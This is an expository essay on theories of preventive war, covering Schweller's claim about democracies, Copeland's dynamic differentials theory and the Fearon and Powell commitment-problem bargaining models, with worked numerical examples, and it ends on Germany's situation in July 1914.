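Levy suggested in 1987 that the preventive motivation might be weaker in democracies. The political scientist Randall Schweller went further in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), writing that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. He wrote that declining democracies had instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on whether the challenger was a democracy.

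Silverstone divides Schweller's explanation of why democracies avoid preventive war into two arguments. The first is that citizens dislike paying for a war that nobody has forced on them, and they can punish leaders at elections or through the legislature. The second is that citizens think it immoral to kill people over a threat that may never materialise. Silverstone points out that the first argument applies to other costly wars too, so only the moral argument applies specifically to preventive war.

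Schweller's definitions limit his claim. He counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths among recognised states, and he treats imperial conquest as a separate subject. He argues that democratic opinion restrains attacks on strong opponents but not on weak ones. He draws on earlier definitions of democracy, one of which requires that at least 30 per cent of men can vote. Adding legal rights and a market economy did not change how he classified any case.

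His cases include Britain and France, which did not use force when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and the United States, which did not attack the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. President Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators", and in 1950 he dismissed the head of the Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, for publicly favouring one. Truman's statements are evidence that he objected on moral grounds, but they do not show that he would have attacked without those objections. Autocracies often hold back too, and Schweller himself mentions that France stayed out of the 1866 war in which Prussia defeated Austria.

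Levy (2008) replied in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* that Schweller's claim was too strong. His counterexamples, there and in related work, include Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. The 1991 war is the weakest example because Iraq had already invaded Kuwait, although American leaders also appealed to fears of an Iraqi nuclear weapon.

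How well the claim survives depends on which version one tests:

| Version of the claim | Best counterexample |
|---|---|
| Democracies never use force preventively | Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor in 1981 |
| They never fight preventive wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths | The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 |
| They never fight such wars against states of comparable strength | Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 |
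| Democratic great powers never fight such wars against other great powers | None among Levy's examples |

A defender of Schweller who dismisses the 1956 case because Israel had other reasons to fight should also dismiss wars that autocracies fought for mixed motives. Schweller counts one such war, Nazi Germany's attack on the Soviet Union, as preventive, although Hitler also wanted territory.

The last version in the table is consistent with the evidence, but there are few cases to test it on because democratic great powers have not often faced a rising rival of similar strength. Suppose that autocracies and democracies are equally likely to attack, and do so in one such situation out of five. Five democracies in a row would still stay at peace about a third of the time by chance.

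Levy finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states, though not incapable of preventive war. Elected leaders suffer the political consequences of a war they start, and they are more likely than autocrats to be removed from office if the war is lost. If they wait, their successors may have to deal with the stronger rival. These incentives would discourage a preventive war even if voters had no moral objection to it.

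The debate over Iraq tested the moral objection to preventive war. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports a pre-war poll in which 66 per cent of Americans preferred deterrence and 25 per cent preventive war. In November 2003, after the invasion, 76 per cent still agreed that the United States should not attack states that posed no imminent threat. Yet 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House had voted to authorise force, as Silverstone notes. Most supporters in Congress linked Iraq to future terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction, though they generally accepted that the threat was not immediate. The minority who opposed the war most often cited a moral objection to preventive war. Public support for preventive war also rose sharply when pollsters described a specific threat, so a government that can make a future danger seem concrete may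 face much less resistance than the general polls suggest.

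## Copeland's theory of the dominant state in decline

Levy lists conditions that make leaders more likely to act on a fear of decline, but he does not predict which state will act or how far it will go. Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, tries to predict both in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) with what he calls dynamic differentials theory. The differentials are gaps in military power between great powers, and the theory is dynamic because leaders care about how those gaps will change as well as how wide they are now.

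Copeland built the theory from parts of three older ones. Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau thought war likely when one state was much stronger than the rest, and they attributed that state's attacks to greed, glory or a lust for power. Copeland agrees that superiority is dangerous but does not assume a lust for power. From neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz he takes the idea that states may fight even if all of them want only security, because no world government protects them. But Waltz's main variable is the number of great powers, which can stay the same for decades while a system moves from peace to war. Copeland therefore follows Organski and Gilpin in studying change over time, though he reverses Organski's conclusion about who attacks.

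### Assumptions

Copeland assumes that states are rational, seek security, and cannot be sure what other states will want in the future. A rising state that is friendly today may have a hostile government in twenty years, when it is much stronger.

Wei Zongyou's (韦宗友, 2002) Chinese review of the book, *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读*, traces the method to microeconomics. An economist can predict how a firm will respond to higher costs by assuming that it wants to maximise profit, without knowing anything about its managers. Copeland similarly assumes that states maximise security. He holds their ideologies, domestic politics and other internal features constant, and works out how their behaviour should change as relative power changes. Waltz thought that a theory of the international system could explain only recurring patterns, and that explaining a particular decision required looking inside the state.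 Copeland claims to explain, without looking inside the state, when leaders will compromise, take a hard line or attack.

Under Copeland's assumptions, only the strongest military power, when it expects to decline, has both the means and the motive to start a major war. A rising state does better to wait, a militarily weak state would probably lose, and a strong state that expects to stay strong has no reason to run the risk. Wei notes that every major war among states that fit these assumptions must therefore be preventive. Levy would not make so strong a claim, since he knows of no war that fear of decline was sufficient to cause.

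Copeland's claim is about which states start major wars, not how often declining states start them. The strongest power could decline peacefully nine times out of ten and still be the state that starts the war the tenth time.

### Two great powers or several

Copeland argues that in a multipolar system, with three or more great powers, a declining state is likely to start a major war only if it has marked military superiority. In a bipolar system, with two, it may attack when it is only equal to its rival, and sometimes even when it is weaker.

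Coalitions account for much of this difference. Suppose the strongest of four great powers has 100 units of military strength. If the other three have 90 each, the strongest state could face a coalition with 270 if it attacked, and would almost certainly lose. If they have 50 each, a coalition would have only 150, and the strongest state might defeat the others one at a time before they combine.

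The state must also consider the powers that stay out of the war. Suppose the same state fights only one of its rivals and wins, but loses 40 of its 100 units of strength. If its rivals had 90 each, it now faces two undamaged powers stronger than itself. If they had 50 each, it is still ahead. In a bipolar system, no third power can join the war against it or benefit afterwards, so a state needs less of an advantage before it attacks.

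Neorealists had concluded that bipolar systems are safer than multipolar ones. They argued that two great powers do not get dragged into war by their allies, have reason to stand firm in distant disputes, and cannot rely on anyone else to arm in their place. Copeland objected in 1996 that this confidence rested on a single case, the Cold War. In the book, Copeland adds three earlier contests between two great powers: Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. All three ended in war when the two sides were about equal. These cases strengthen the evidence, although the last requires treating sixteenth-century Europe as bipolar when the Ottoman Empire was also fighting the Habsburgs. Copeland concluded that the multipolar world some neorealists feared after the Cold War would be much less prone to major war than a bipolar one.

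How historians can test the theory depends on whether the system is multipolar or bipolar. Henripin quotes Douglas Lemke's remark that if Copeland is right, wars should begin long before the rising state catches up. This holds for multipolar systems, but in a bipolar system Copeland, like Organski, allows for war at rough equality. Historians therefore cannot tell from the date of such a war which of them is right. They would have to establish whether the attacker expected to rise or to fall.

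Henripin also asks how a dominant state can arise at all if other great powers combine against strength, since they ought to attack it together while it is still growing and few such wars have happened. Henripin accepts that part of the answer is that each state would rather leave resistance to the others. Copeland's theory therefore requires coalitions that are too slow to stop a state from becoming superior but strong enough to deter one that is only equal. These requirements are compatible, because governments fight more readily when someone attacks them than when a neighbour is merely growing. But an attacker's odds then depend partly on how quickly its opponents would unite, which comparing the great powers one by one does not reveal.

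### Forms of decline

Copeland thinks major war also becomes more likely when leaders see decline as deep and inevitable. Leaders can learn little about the depth or inevitability of decline from which state has the strongest army, so he also looks at economic and potential power. Wei notes that potential power here includes education and undeveloped land.

The theory distinguishes three forms of decline. In *entrenched relative stagnation*, a state's economy, technology and social foundations deteriorate relative to those of its rivals, and its leaders cannot find a reform that would let it keep up.

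*Inferiority in economic and potential power* can threaten a state whose own economy is thriving. Suppose a country has 60 million people, excellent factories and the best army in its region. Its neighbour has 150 million people, more land and more minerals, but little industry. Once the neighbour builds factories, it can afford a much larger army. The smaller country cannot prevent this through reform, which will not give it another 90 million people. An arms race would not help for long either, since the neighbour will eventually outspend it. Copeland therefore expects a militarily superior state to take greater risks the further it lags behind in economic and potential power.

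*Power oscillations* are short-term swings in military or diplomatic strength, such as may occur when a rival pulls ahead in an arms race or wins a useful ally. The state that falls behind can hope to recover by building more weapons or finding allies. According to Wei, Copeland expects oscillations to lead to harder policies or crises but hardly ever to war, while stagnation and inferior potential generally lead to preventive war in both bipolar and multipolar systems.

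Egypt's purchase of Czech arms in 1955 resembles what Copeland calls an oscillation, yet Israel went to war. Copeland's theory covers only great powers, so this case doesn't refute it, but it suggests that smaller states may fight over changes in power that he considers too shallow to cause a major war.

Leaders may also struggle to tell the forms apart at the time. A rival's lead in a new weapon could last three years or be the first sign of a permanent advantage in science and industry.

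Copeland has since added expectations about trade to his theory. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014), he argues that trade can promote either peace or war, depending on whether leaders expect it to continue. A state that depends on imported oil has a reason to stay at peace while it expects the oil to keep flowing. If its leaders expect suppliers to cut it off, they expect decline, even if the economy is booming. Responsible Statecraft reports that Copeland calls this broader theory "dynamic realism". His 2024 book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, applies it to 250 years of American foreign policy, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

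### Options short of war

A declining state can do many things besides attack. Wikisum's *Copeland*, an archived set of graduate students' notes that quotes the book at length, gives five options, from softest to hardest:

- reassure or accommodate the rival
- do nothing
- deter or contain it
- start a crisis
- start a war

Harder policies are more likely to halt the decline, but they are also more likely to cause an *inadvertent war*, which neither side intended but which grows out of a crisis or rivalry. For example, a declining state might put missiles near its rival's border to strengthen its position. The rival then fears a surprise attack and prepares to strike first, and the declining state sees these preparations and fears an attack too.

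A preventive motive can lie behind a war that nobody planned. Wikisum lists several paths to war. In some, leaders want war from the outset and either attack without warning or use a crisis as an excuse. In another, they start a crisis to win concessions and fight when they fail to get them, because they prefer war to the status quo. But leaders may also prefer peace and attack only because they think the other side is about to. Or they may be content with the status quo, take a public stand during a crisis, and then fight because backing down would make them look weak in later disputes.

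Copeland assumes that leaders choose the policy with the highest *expected probability of survival*, meaning the state's overall chance of surviving the foreseeable future. Six variables determine how the options compare. The illustration below uses invented numbers and assumes that losing a war would end the state's independence.

| Variable | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Present gap in military power | The state has a 70% chance of surviving a war now |
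| Depth of the coming decline | If it declines and the rival attacks, it has an 80% chance of defeat |
| Likelihood of decline without strong action | 90% |
| How far a harder policy would reduce the decline | Containment cuts the chance of decline to 50% |
| Risk that the harder policy causes an inadvertent war | 10% |
| Likelihood that the rival attacks later, if it has been able to rise | 50% |

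If the state does nothing, its chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its chance of survival is 0.64. A war now gives it a 0.70 chance of survival, so if these were the only choices, it should attack.

Containment gives the state a better chance of survival. It leads to an inadvertent war with probability 0.10, and the state survives that war with probability 0.70. Otherwise the chance of later destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20, so the state survives with probability 0.80. The overall probability of survival is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.79, so a rational leader would contain the rival rather than attack it.

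Now suppose the rival has a huge population and vast resources. Containment slows its growth only a little, lowering the chance of decline from 90 to 85 per cent. The same calculation gives containment 0.66, so war, at 0.70, is now the best choice. The rival's hostility and today's balance of forces are the same as before, but the dominant state has less chance of stopping its decline. In this example war becomes the better choice whenever containment leaves the chance of decline above 75 per cent.

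Even then the leader should consider the options in between. Suppose starting a crisis carried a 30 per cent risk of inadvertent war but would cut the chance of decline to 60 per cent, for instance by forcing the rival to give up a key ally. The state's chance of survival would then be 0.74, compared with 0.70 if it chose war. The theory explains dangerous Cold War crises that ended without fighting in this way. Polarity also affects the result. If other great powers would join the war and reduce the state's chance of surviving it from 0.70 to 0.55, containment would again be slightly better than either war or doing nothing, even against the rival with huge resources.

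The numbers also illustrate Copeland's main prediction, that leaders will accept a higher risk of inadvertent war as the decline they face becomes more severe. Suppose a hard-line policy always halves the chance of decline and the other values stay as they are in the table. When decline is 10 per cent likely, the policy is worth adopting if its risk of inadvertent war is below about 7 per cent. That limit rises to 25 per cent when decline is 30 per cent likely, and to 50 per cent when decline is 50 per cent likely. Doing nothing becomes more dangerous as decline becomes more likely, so the extra danger of a crisis matters less.

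Henripin rejects the rule of maximising survival. He argues that if states care only about surviving, their leaders will do anything, including start a preventive war, to remove even a tiny risk of destruction. This overlooks the risk that war itself poses to survival. When decline is only 10 per cent likely in the example, the chance of survival is 0.96 if the state does nothing and 0.70 if it goes to war, so a leader who cared only about survival would leave the rival alone.

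His broader complaint is harder to answer. Under the rule, leaders should prefer war at 0.70 to containment at 0.66 even if the war would kill millions of people. Many leaders would surely accept a slightly higher risk to the state to avoid those deaths. Copeland could reply, as Waltz does about theories generally, that an unrealistic assumption can still produce good predictions. But if leaders give weight to the loss of life, they will stay at peace in many situations where Copeland expects them to fight.

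### Fear of the rival's intentions

The example assumes a 50 percent chance that a rival would attack once it had risen. Changing that figure affects the result more than most other changes do.

| Chance that a risen rival attacks | Do nothing | Containment that cuts the chance of decline to 50% | Containment that cuts it to 85% | War now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
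| 50% | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

War is the worst choice at 25 per cent, even against the rival with huge resources, and the best choice at 100 per cent, even when containment works well. Henripin, following the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro, says that the leaders in Copeland's theory worry about the possibility of a future attack rather than its probability. If so, they act as though they were in the bottom row.

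Their caution has some justification. Jervis explains in *Theories of International Relations* that even defensive realists, who generally see world politics as fairly benign, accept that other states' motives are hard to read and can change. A government that judges its rival correctly today may face a different regime once the rival is stronger, and after a defeat it cannot correct the mistake of having trusted that rival.

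Copeland's theory has an internal difficulty. If rising states do better to wait, a rival that overtakes the dominant state and keeps growing should be no threat. The rival becomes dangerous if it later begins to decline, or if it wants something other than security, such as territory or glory. Copeland can reasonably answer that leaders do not know whether their rivals are really seeking security. But then the fear that leads declining states to war in his theory comes largely from motives that he holds constant when he predicts what states will do.

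Leaders also have some evidence about intentions. Henripin cites Andrew Kydd's argument that a rising state can show its preferences credibly. It might keep its army too small for conquest, or settle border disputes with weak neighbours on generous terms, steps that would hinder a state bent on expansion. In the example, such reassurance could be better than war. If the declining state accepts that it will certainly be overtaken, but a settlement lowers the chance of a later attack to 30 per cent, its chance of survival is 0.76. Leaders can learn more from such evidence about the present government than about its successors, so it can lower their estimate of the chance of a later attack, but not to zero.

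Charles Glaser's theory, which Copeland (2011) discusses, treats leaders' uncertainty about an adversary's motives as a separate cause, alongside power and the relative ease of attack and defence. This is a better starting point than assuming the worst about those motives. In his earlier book, by contrast, Copeland expects future American policy toward China to depend less on Chinese good will than on how deep and inevitable Americans believe their own decline to be, as Wei reports. He did advise engagement in 2000, when the United States was far ahead in military, economic and potential power, but he thought that a decade or two of rapid Chinese growth would force a harder choice.

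Fearing the worst is rational when the precaution carries little risk, as with buying insurance against an unlikely fire. But a preventive war in the example has a 30 per cent chance of destroying the state, so leaders should want strong evidence of hostile intentions before starting one. Against the rival with huge resources, war is the best of the policies in the table only if leaders put the chance of a later attack above about 44 per cent.

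### Perceptions and the problem of refutation

Leaders act on the decline they expect, so a historian applying Copeland's theory has to find out what they believed. Large governments have many officials who assess the future, and their archives will usually record both fears of decline and judgments that it was shallow or reversible. As with Levy's conditions, this makes almost any decision easy to explain afterwards.

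The number of variables adds to the problem. In the example, containment is the best policy if it leaves a 70 per cent chance of decline, but war is best if containment leaves an 80 per cent chance. No historian can measure a past statesman's expectations that precisely. Henripin argues more generally that theories of major war are hard to refute when they predict only loosely how their variables move together.

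Kirshner, in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, describes a deeper uncertainty. Leaders do not know exactly how the world works, so they have to guess, and often guess differently. Two ministers with the same figures on a rival's population and steel output could disagree about whether it will become a great industrial power or collapse in revolution. If both views are reasonable, the balance of power alone does not determine what their country will do. Policy will depend partly on which minister is in office, a factor Copeland leaves out.

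The theory can still be tested because the evidence for some of its variables does not depend on the decision for war. Historians can compare populations, resources and armies without inferring what leaders believed. They can also give more weight to private forecasts that leaders made before a crisis than to justifications they gave during it. Wei praises Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* for its use of British, French, German, Austrian and American documents. In a review of the book, Reed (2001) found Copeland's diagnosis "substantially correct", but Henripin notes that other scholars dispute his reading of the historical events.

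Copeland's prediction about who will start a major war is the easiest part of his theory to disprove. It would be strong evidence against him if leaders started one while privately expecting their country to keep gaining on every rival, or if a state in a multipolar system attacked without marked military superiority. His predictions about timing are harder to disprove, because a defender can usually revise the account of how deep leaders thought their decline would be or how likely they thought they were to reverse it. The most informative peaceful cases are therefore those in which leaders recorded beforehand that they expected a deep and unavoidable decline, had the strength to fight, and still did not attack.

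## Why rising and declining states cannot always make a deal

Copeland's survival calculation covers the choice from only one side. But both states lose lives and wealth in a war, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory and influence the war would produce. Kim and Morrow relied on this reasoning when they argued that a declining state will grant its rival's demands as the rival grows. A theory of preventive war has to explain why the two states sometimes fail to agree.

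In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main explanations for war that do not depend on foolish or bloodthirsty leaders. One is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff put the odds of beating Russia at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they refused to compromise. Japan could not convince them otherwise, because they had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and revealing its plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

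The other explanation is the *commitment problem*, which can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. A rising state may promise to accept a modest share of what is in dispute. Once it is stronger, it will be able to get more, and no authority above the two states can hold it to its promise. The declining state foresees this and may attack while its odds are still good.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues that political scientists have relied too heavily on ignorance to explain war. After several years of fighting, the two sides usually know each other's strength well, so ignorance cannot easily explain why they keep fighting. Models based only on ignorance also imply that a state that knew exactly what would satisfy its rival would always make that concession, however large.

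### A worked example

Suppose state A is declining and state B is rising. In every period they divide a prize worth 1, such as the revenue from a disputed province. They value next period's prize at *d* times this period's, where *d* is less than 1, so the whole prize in every period is worth 1/(1 − *d*) today. If A fights now, it wins with probability *p1* and keeps the prize for good. If it loses, it gets nothing. Either way the war costs it *c*. War now is therefore worth

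*p1*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

If A waits, its chance of winning drops to *p2* in the next period and stays there. B can then make demands that leave A no better off than if it fought at these worse odds. So from the second period on, peace is worth *p2*/(1 − *d*) − *c* to A, or zero if that figure is negative, because B cannot take more than the whole prize. The most B can do to make up for this is to let A have the entire prize in the first period. A attacks if

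*p1*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × [*p2*/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

Suppose *d* is 0.9, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 10. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now, and fighting reduces its payoff by 1, so war now is worth 7 − 1 = 6. If A's chance will drop to 40 per cent, the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.7, and A attacks. If its chance will drop only to 68 per cent, the best peace is worth 6.22, and A accepts a deal.

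The dividing line is about 66 per cent, so a drop of less than five percentage points is enough to cause war. This is because B can give A only a little in advance. If power were not shifting, A would need 0.6 of the prize in each period to match the value of war. B can hand over the whole prize now, but that gives A only an extra 0.4, and only once. Every percentage point that A loses reduces its share in all later periods, a total loss of 0.09 in today's terms, so A loses 2.7 from a drop of 30 points.

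Both states would still prefer some deals to war. If B also loses 1 by fighting, war now is worth 2 to B, and the two states together waste 2 of the 10 available. A permanent division that gave 6.5 to A and 3.5 to B would leave both better off than war. But when B offers this division, A knows that B could get 5 by fighting in the next period and would then no longer accept 3.5.

Fearon notes that the declining state, A, has a commitment problem too. If A could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept larger demands, the rising state, B, could not exploit its new strength, and A would have no need to attack in the first period. But A's threat to fight later is not believable, because by the second period A would do at least as well by giving in.

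Fearon's model does not require the rising state to be aggressive, or the declining state to be unsure of its rival's aims. The declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, "not because it fears being attacked". His example is the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had also conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to give it considerable bargaining leverage. Fearon's account explains how decline could lead to war even between states that have no wish to destroy each other, so it is easier to apply to ordinary disputes over territory and influence. Unlike Copeland's theory, it does not have to explain why a rising state would attack the declining one after overtaking it.

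### Bargaining power and the cost of war

In the example, as in Fearon's model, B makes every demand, so A gets the worst possible terms later. Powell derives a condition that holds regardless of who makes the offers. B will never accept less in peace than it could get by fighting, so the most it can credibly promise A from the next period on is the value of all prizes from then on minus what war would then be worth to B. If this amount plus the whole current prize is still worth less to A than fighting now, no way of bargaining will prevent war.

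If A's chance of winning drops to 40 per cent, B could get 5 by fighting later, so A could get at most 5. Peace would then be worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to A, which is more than 3.7 but still less than 6.

| A's later chance of winning | Cost of war to each state | Value to A of war now | Peace if B makes every demand | The most B can credibly offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1 | 6 | 6.22 | 8.02 | Deal |
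| 50% | 1 | 6 | 4.6 | 6.4 | Depends on how they bargain |
| 40% | 1 | 6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | War |
| 40% | 8 | −1 | 1 | 10 | A does not attack |

War is unavoidable only when A's chance of winning drops below about 46 per cent. Between 46 and 66 per cent, whether the states fight depends on how much bargaining power A keeps, which neither state's military strength fully determines.

The last row could represent a nuclear war, in which A would lose more than it could possibly win. A does not attack, although the same shift in power led to war when fighting did little damage. Without the minimum of zero, Fearon's published formula would wrongly predict war here, because it assumes that B's later demand does not exceed the whole prize.

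More moderate costs may not prevent war. If B makes every demand, A would attack at any cost below 6. Raising the cost from 1 to 4 lowers the value to A of fighting now from 6 to 3, but it also lowers the value of peace from 3.7 to 1, because A's threat to fight later becomes weaker. If A has more bargaining power, a small increase can prevent war. Once war costs each state 1.3 instead of 1, B can credibly offer just enough to satisfy A.

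In another version of the model, Powell assumes that fighting destroys a fixed fraction of everything in dispute. If both states are very patient, war then occurs only if the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than the fraction destroyed divided by the fraction left. The fall has to exceed 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth, and 43 points if it destroys three-tenths. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough to cause it.

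Powell finds that preemptive war can arise in much the same way. A state that negotiates when it could strike first gives its adversary the chance to strike first instead. Choosing to talk immediately worsens its odds, just as waiting worsens a declining state's odds. In both cases, war results from an expected loss of power that a promise cannot make up for.

### What the example leaves out

Fearon's model treats each state as a single decision-maker who is neutral about risk. Powell considers a state in which two factions compete for control. If winning a war would improve the governing faction's chance of staying in power, that faction may prefer a larger share of what the war leaves to a smaller share of what peace would preserve. The other faction would gain from compensating it for keeping the peace, but cannot be trusted to share the gains after taking office. Powell's argument makes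 Levy's point about struggling governments more precise by showing how a leader can reject a settlement that would benefit the country.

The example also assumes that armed peace costs nothing. Suppose A already holds the whole prize and can deter B, but only by spending 45 per cent of the prize on its armed forces in every period. Peace is then worth 5.5 to A, less than the 6 it expects from a war that would end the threat. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He apparently believed that deterrence would work, but was concerned about how long the country could pay for it.

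The assumption that victory is final matters more. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. Most wars do not eliminate the loser, so a beaten rival can start growing again. In the example, the result of the war might last only five periods, after which A and B would return to the division they would have reached in peace. War would then be worth 3.64 to A and peace 3.7, so A would do slightly better to accept its decline. To justify the war, A has to expect victory to last at least six periods. Germany's recovery within two decades of its defeat in 1918 suggests that leaders should not assume a victory will last.

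### Slow shifts that continue

Powell's condition compares A's position now with its position in the next period, so it seems to apply only to sudden shifts. A new weapon might cause one, but economies and populations usually change the balance between great powers over decades. If only sudden shifts led to war, the theory would explain little about the declines that Organski and Copeland wrote about.

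In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), Colin Krainin argued that a shift in power too slow to cause war from one period to the next can still cause it if it goes on long enough. The rising state will not accept a thirty-year settlement that leaves it worse off than a war it could fight in year twenty. Its strength in the distant future therefore limits what it can promise today.

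Suppose in the example that A's chance of winning falls from 70 to 60 per cent and then stays there. B can credibly offer A a peace worth up to 7.3, more than the 6 A would get by fighting now, so a deal is possible. But if A loses ten points a year for five years, its chance falls to 20 per cent. B could then get 7 by fighting, worth about 4.13 today after discounting. Any lasting peace must give B at least that much, which leaves A no more than 5.87. A would rather fight now, so no lasting settlement is possible, even though each yearly drop is no larger than the one in the first case.

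This makes the commitment problem much more relevant to great powers, and it makes leaders' patience and forecasts important. In Organski's theory, impatience gave a rising state a reason to attack early, but here it helps keep the peace, because leaders who care little about the distant future will not fight to avoid a poor bargain in thirty years. A declining state also has less reason to think that a deal will fail if it doubts whether its rival can keep growing for five more periods.

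### Shifts that a state chooses

In Fearon's and Krainin's models, power shifts regardless of what governments choose. That is a reasonable assumption for population growth, but governments choose whether to build nuclear weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments of this kind, and that accounting for this choice changes the models' prediction.

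If A can see B's build-up in time, the two should stay at peace. Suppose A and B share the prize 70–30, in line with their present odds of winning a war. Peace is worth 7 to A and 3 to B, while war is worth 6 to A and 2 to B. B could start a weapons programme that would cut A's chance of winning to 40 per cent. A would see the programme and attack, since waiting would be worth at most 3.7. B would then get 2 instead of 3, so the threat of preventive war deters it from starting the programme, and A has no reason to attack.

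The result changes if B can hide the programme. If B succeeds, it gets 30 per cent of the prize now and 70 per cent in every later period, which is worth 6.6. Ignoring the cost of the weapons, B should arm in secret unless it thinks A is at least 78 per cent likely to find out and attack in time. A knows that B is tempted, and would get 7 by waiting if B is not arming and 3.4 if B is. A therefore does better to attack once it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above 28 per cent. This means A may attack even when B is probably not arming.

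Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. The threat of an effective attack deters most real programmes, but effectiveness also lowers the level of suspicion at which A attacks. In the example, halving the cost of war to A lowers that level from 28 to about 16 per cent. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which they attribute to American uncertainty about whether Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. After the invasion, American inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

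Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 is harder for the theory to explain, because Egypt had not hidden its arms purchase. A defender of the theory could reply that Israel was not yet ready to fight when Egypt bought the weapons, so it could not make a believable threat. This kind of deterrence works only if the declining state can act as soon as it discovers the build-up, and the rising state knows it can.

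Debs and Monteiro's argument also explains strikes on weapons programmes better than it explains wars over long-term economic decline. B can cancel a missile programme without harming its people, but few governments would keep their country poor to reassure a neighbour. To stop B's growth, A would also have to threaten war over peaceful economic activity.

### What could make a deal possible

B could give up some of its new strength if that strength would keep it from honouring a deal. Fearon points out that a rising state can have reason to do this, since it may avert an attack. In the original example, A's chance of winning is due to drop to 40 per cent. B could give up enough territory or weapons to keep that chance at 66 per cent, and would then get about 4 from peace instead of 2 from war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory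 was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

A government can transfer land and warships, but not a young population or the skills of its engineers. Transfers also create new commitment problems. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

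Fearon showed in later work, which Powell discusses, that two states should be able to avoid war if they can divide territory into pieces so small that each one changes the military balance only slightly. A deal can fail when a single piece, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, sharply improves its holder's odds of winning a war. Powell adds that if war destroys a substantial part of what the states are fighting over, this improvement has to be fairly large to prevent a deal. Ordinary hills and rivers should therefore not prevent one, but a position such as the Golan Heights might.

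Verification is most useful against the danger that Debs and Monteiro describe. Inspectors who can reliably show that B is not arming remove A's reason to attack on suspicion, and they make it harder for B to arm in secret. But inspectors who can find a hidden programme may also learn where B's forces are and how to defeat them. B may therefore refuse inspections even if it has nothing to hide, and A may take the refusal as a sign that B is arming.

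Inspection helps much less with the problem in Fearon's model, where A already knows how strong B will become. Fearon's example is a Russian promise before 1914 not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. Monitoring would have been difficult, but even with perfect monitoring, Austria would only have learned that a stronger Russia was breaking a promise Austria could no longer enforce. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence, where verification would raise further difficulties.

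A guarantor could enforce the promise. Fearon compares states tempted to strike first to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but cannot trust each other without a sheriff. Powell makes a similar comparison with binding arbitration. Even a prize that nobody can divide, such as a holy site, need not cause war, because the states could draw lots for it with the same odds they would have in battle, provided someone could make the loser accept the result. In the example, a 70–30 lottery for the whole prize would be worth 7 to A and 3 to B, compared with 6 and 2 from war.

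A great power can sometimes enforce an agreement between small states. An agreement between great powers would need a guarantor strong enough to punish B after its rise, and B would have to believe that the guarantor would do so. If the two states agreed on a permanent 60–40 division in A's favour, B could gain 3 by breaking the agreement once it became strong, so the guarantor would have to be able to impose a loss greater than 3. In a multipolar system, a coalition of the other great powers might be able to do this, although its members may quarrel or decide that B would be a better ally than A. In a bipolar system, no third state is strong enough.

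## Germany in July 1914

In 1914 Germany had the strongest army on the continent, but its leaders expected Russia to overtake them. No treaty could have assured them how a stronger Russia would behave, because no authority in Europe could hold a great power to its promises. If fear of decline ever leads the strongest military power to start a major war, historians should find that it did so in this case.

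The forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) debated whether it did. The historian Marc Trachtenberg wrote the main essay, and Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker replied. Levy gave his view at a round table with the historians William Mulligan, Thomas Otte and John Röhl.

### The growth of Russian power

In 1905 Russia lost a war to Japan and went through a revolution. *Beginning the Great War* (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014) describes how quickly it recovered. By 1917, Russia's "Great Programme" of reform would enlarge the army by 40 per cent and the officer corps by 29 per cent. French loans helped to pay for the build-up. New railways in Russian Poland would let the army mobilise faster.

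Russia's railways worried Germany because the German war plan, the Schlieffen Plan, required most of the German army to defeat France in the west before the slow Russian army was ready to fight in the east. Each day Russia saved in mobilising left Germany one day less to beat France. German leaders concluded that by 1917 they could no longer be confident of winning a war on two fronts.

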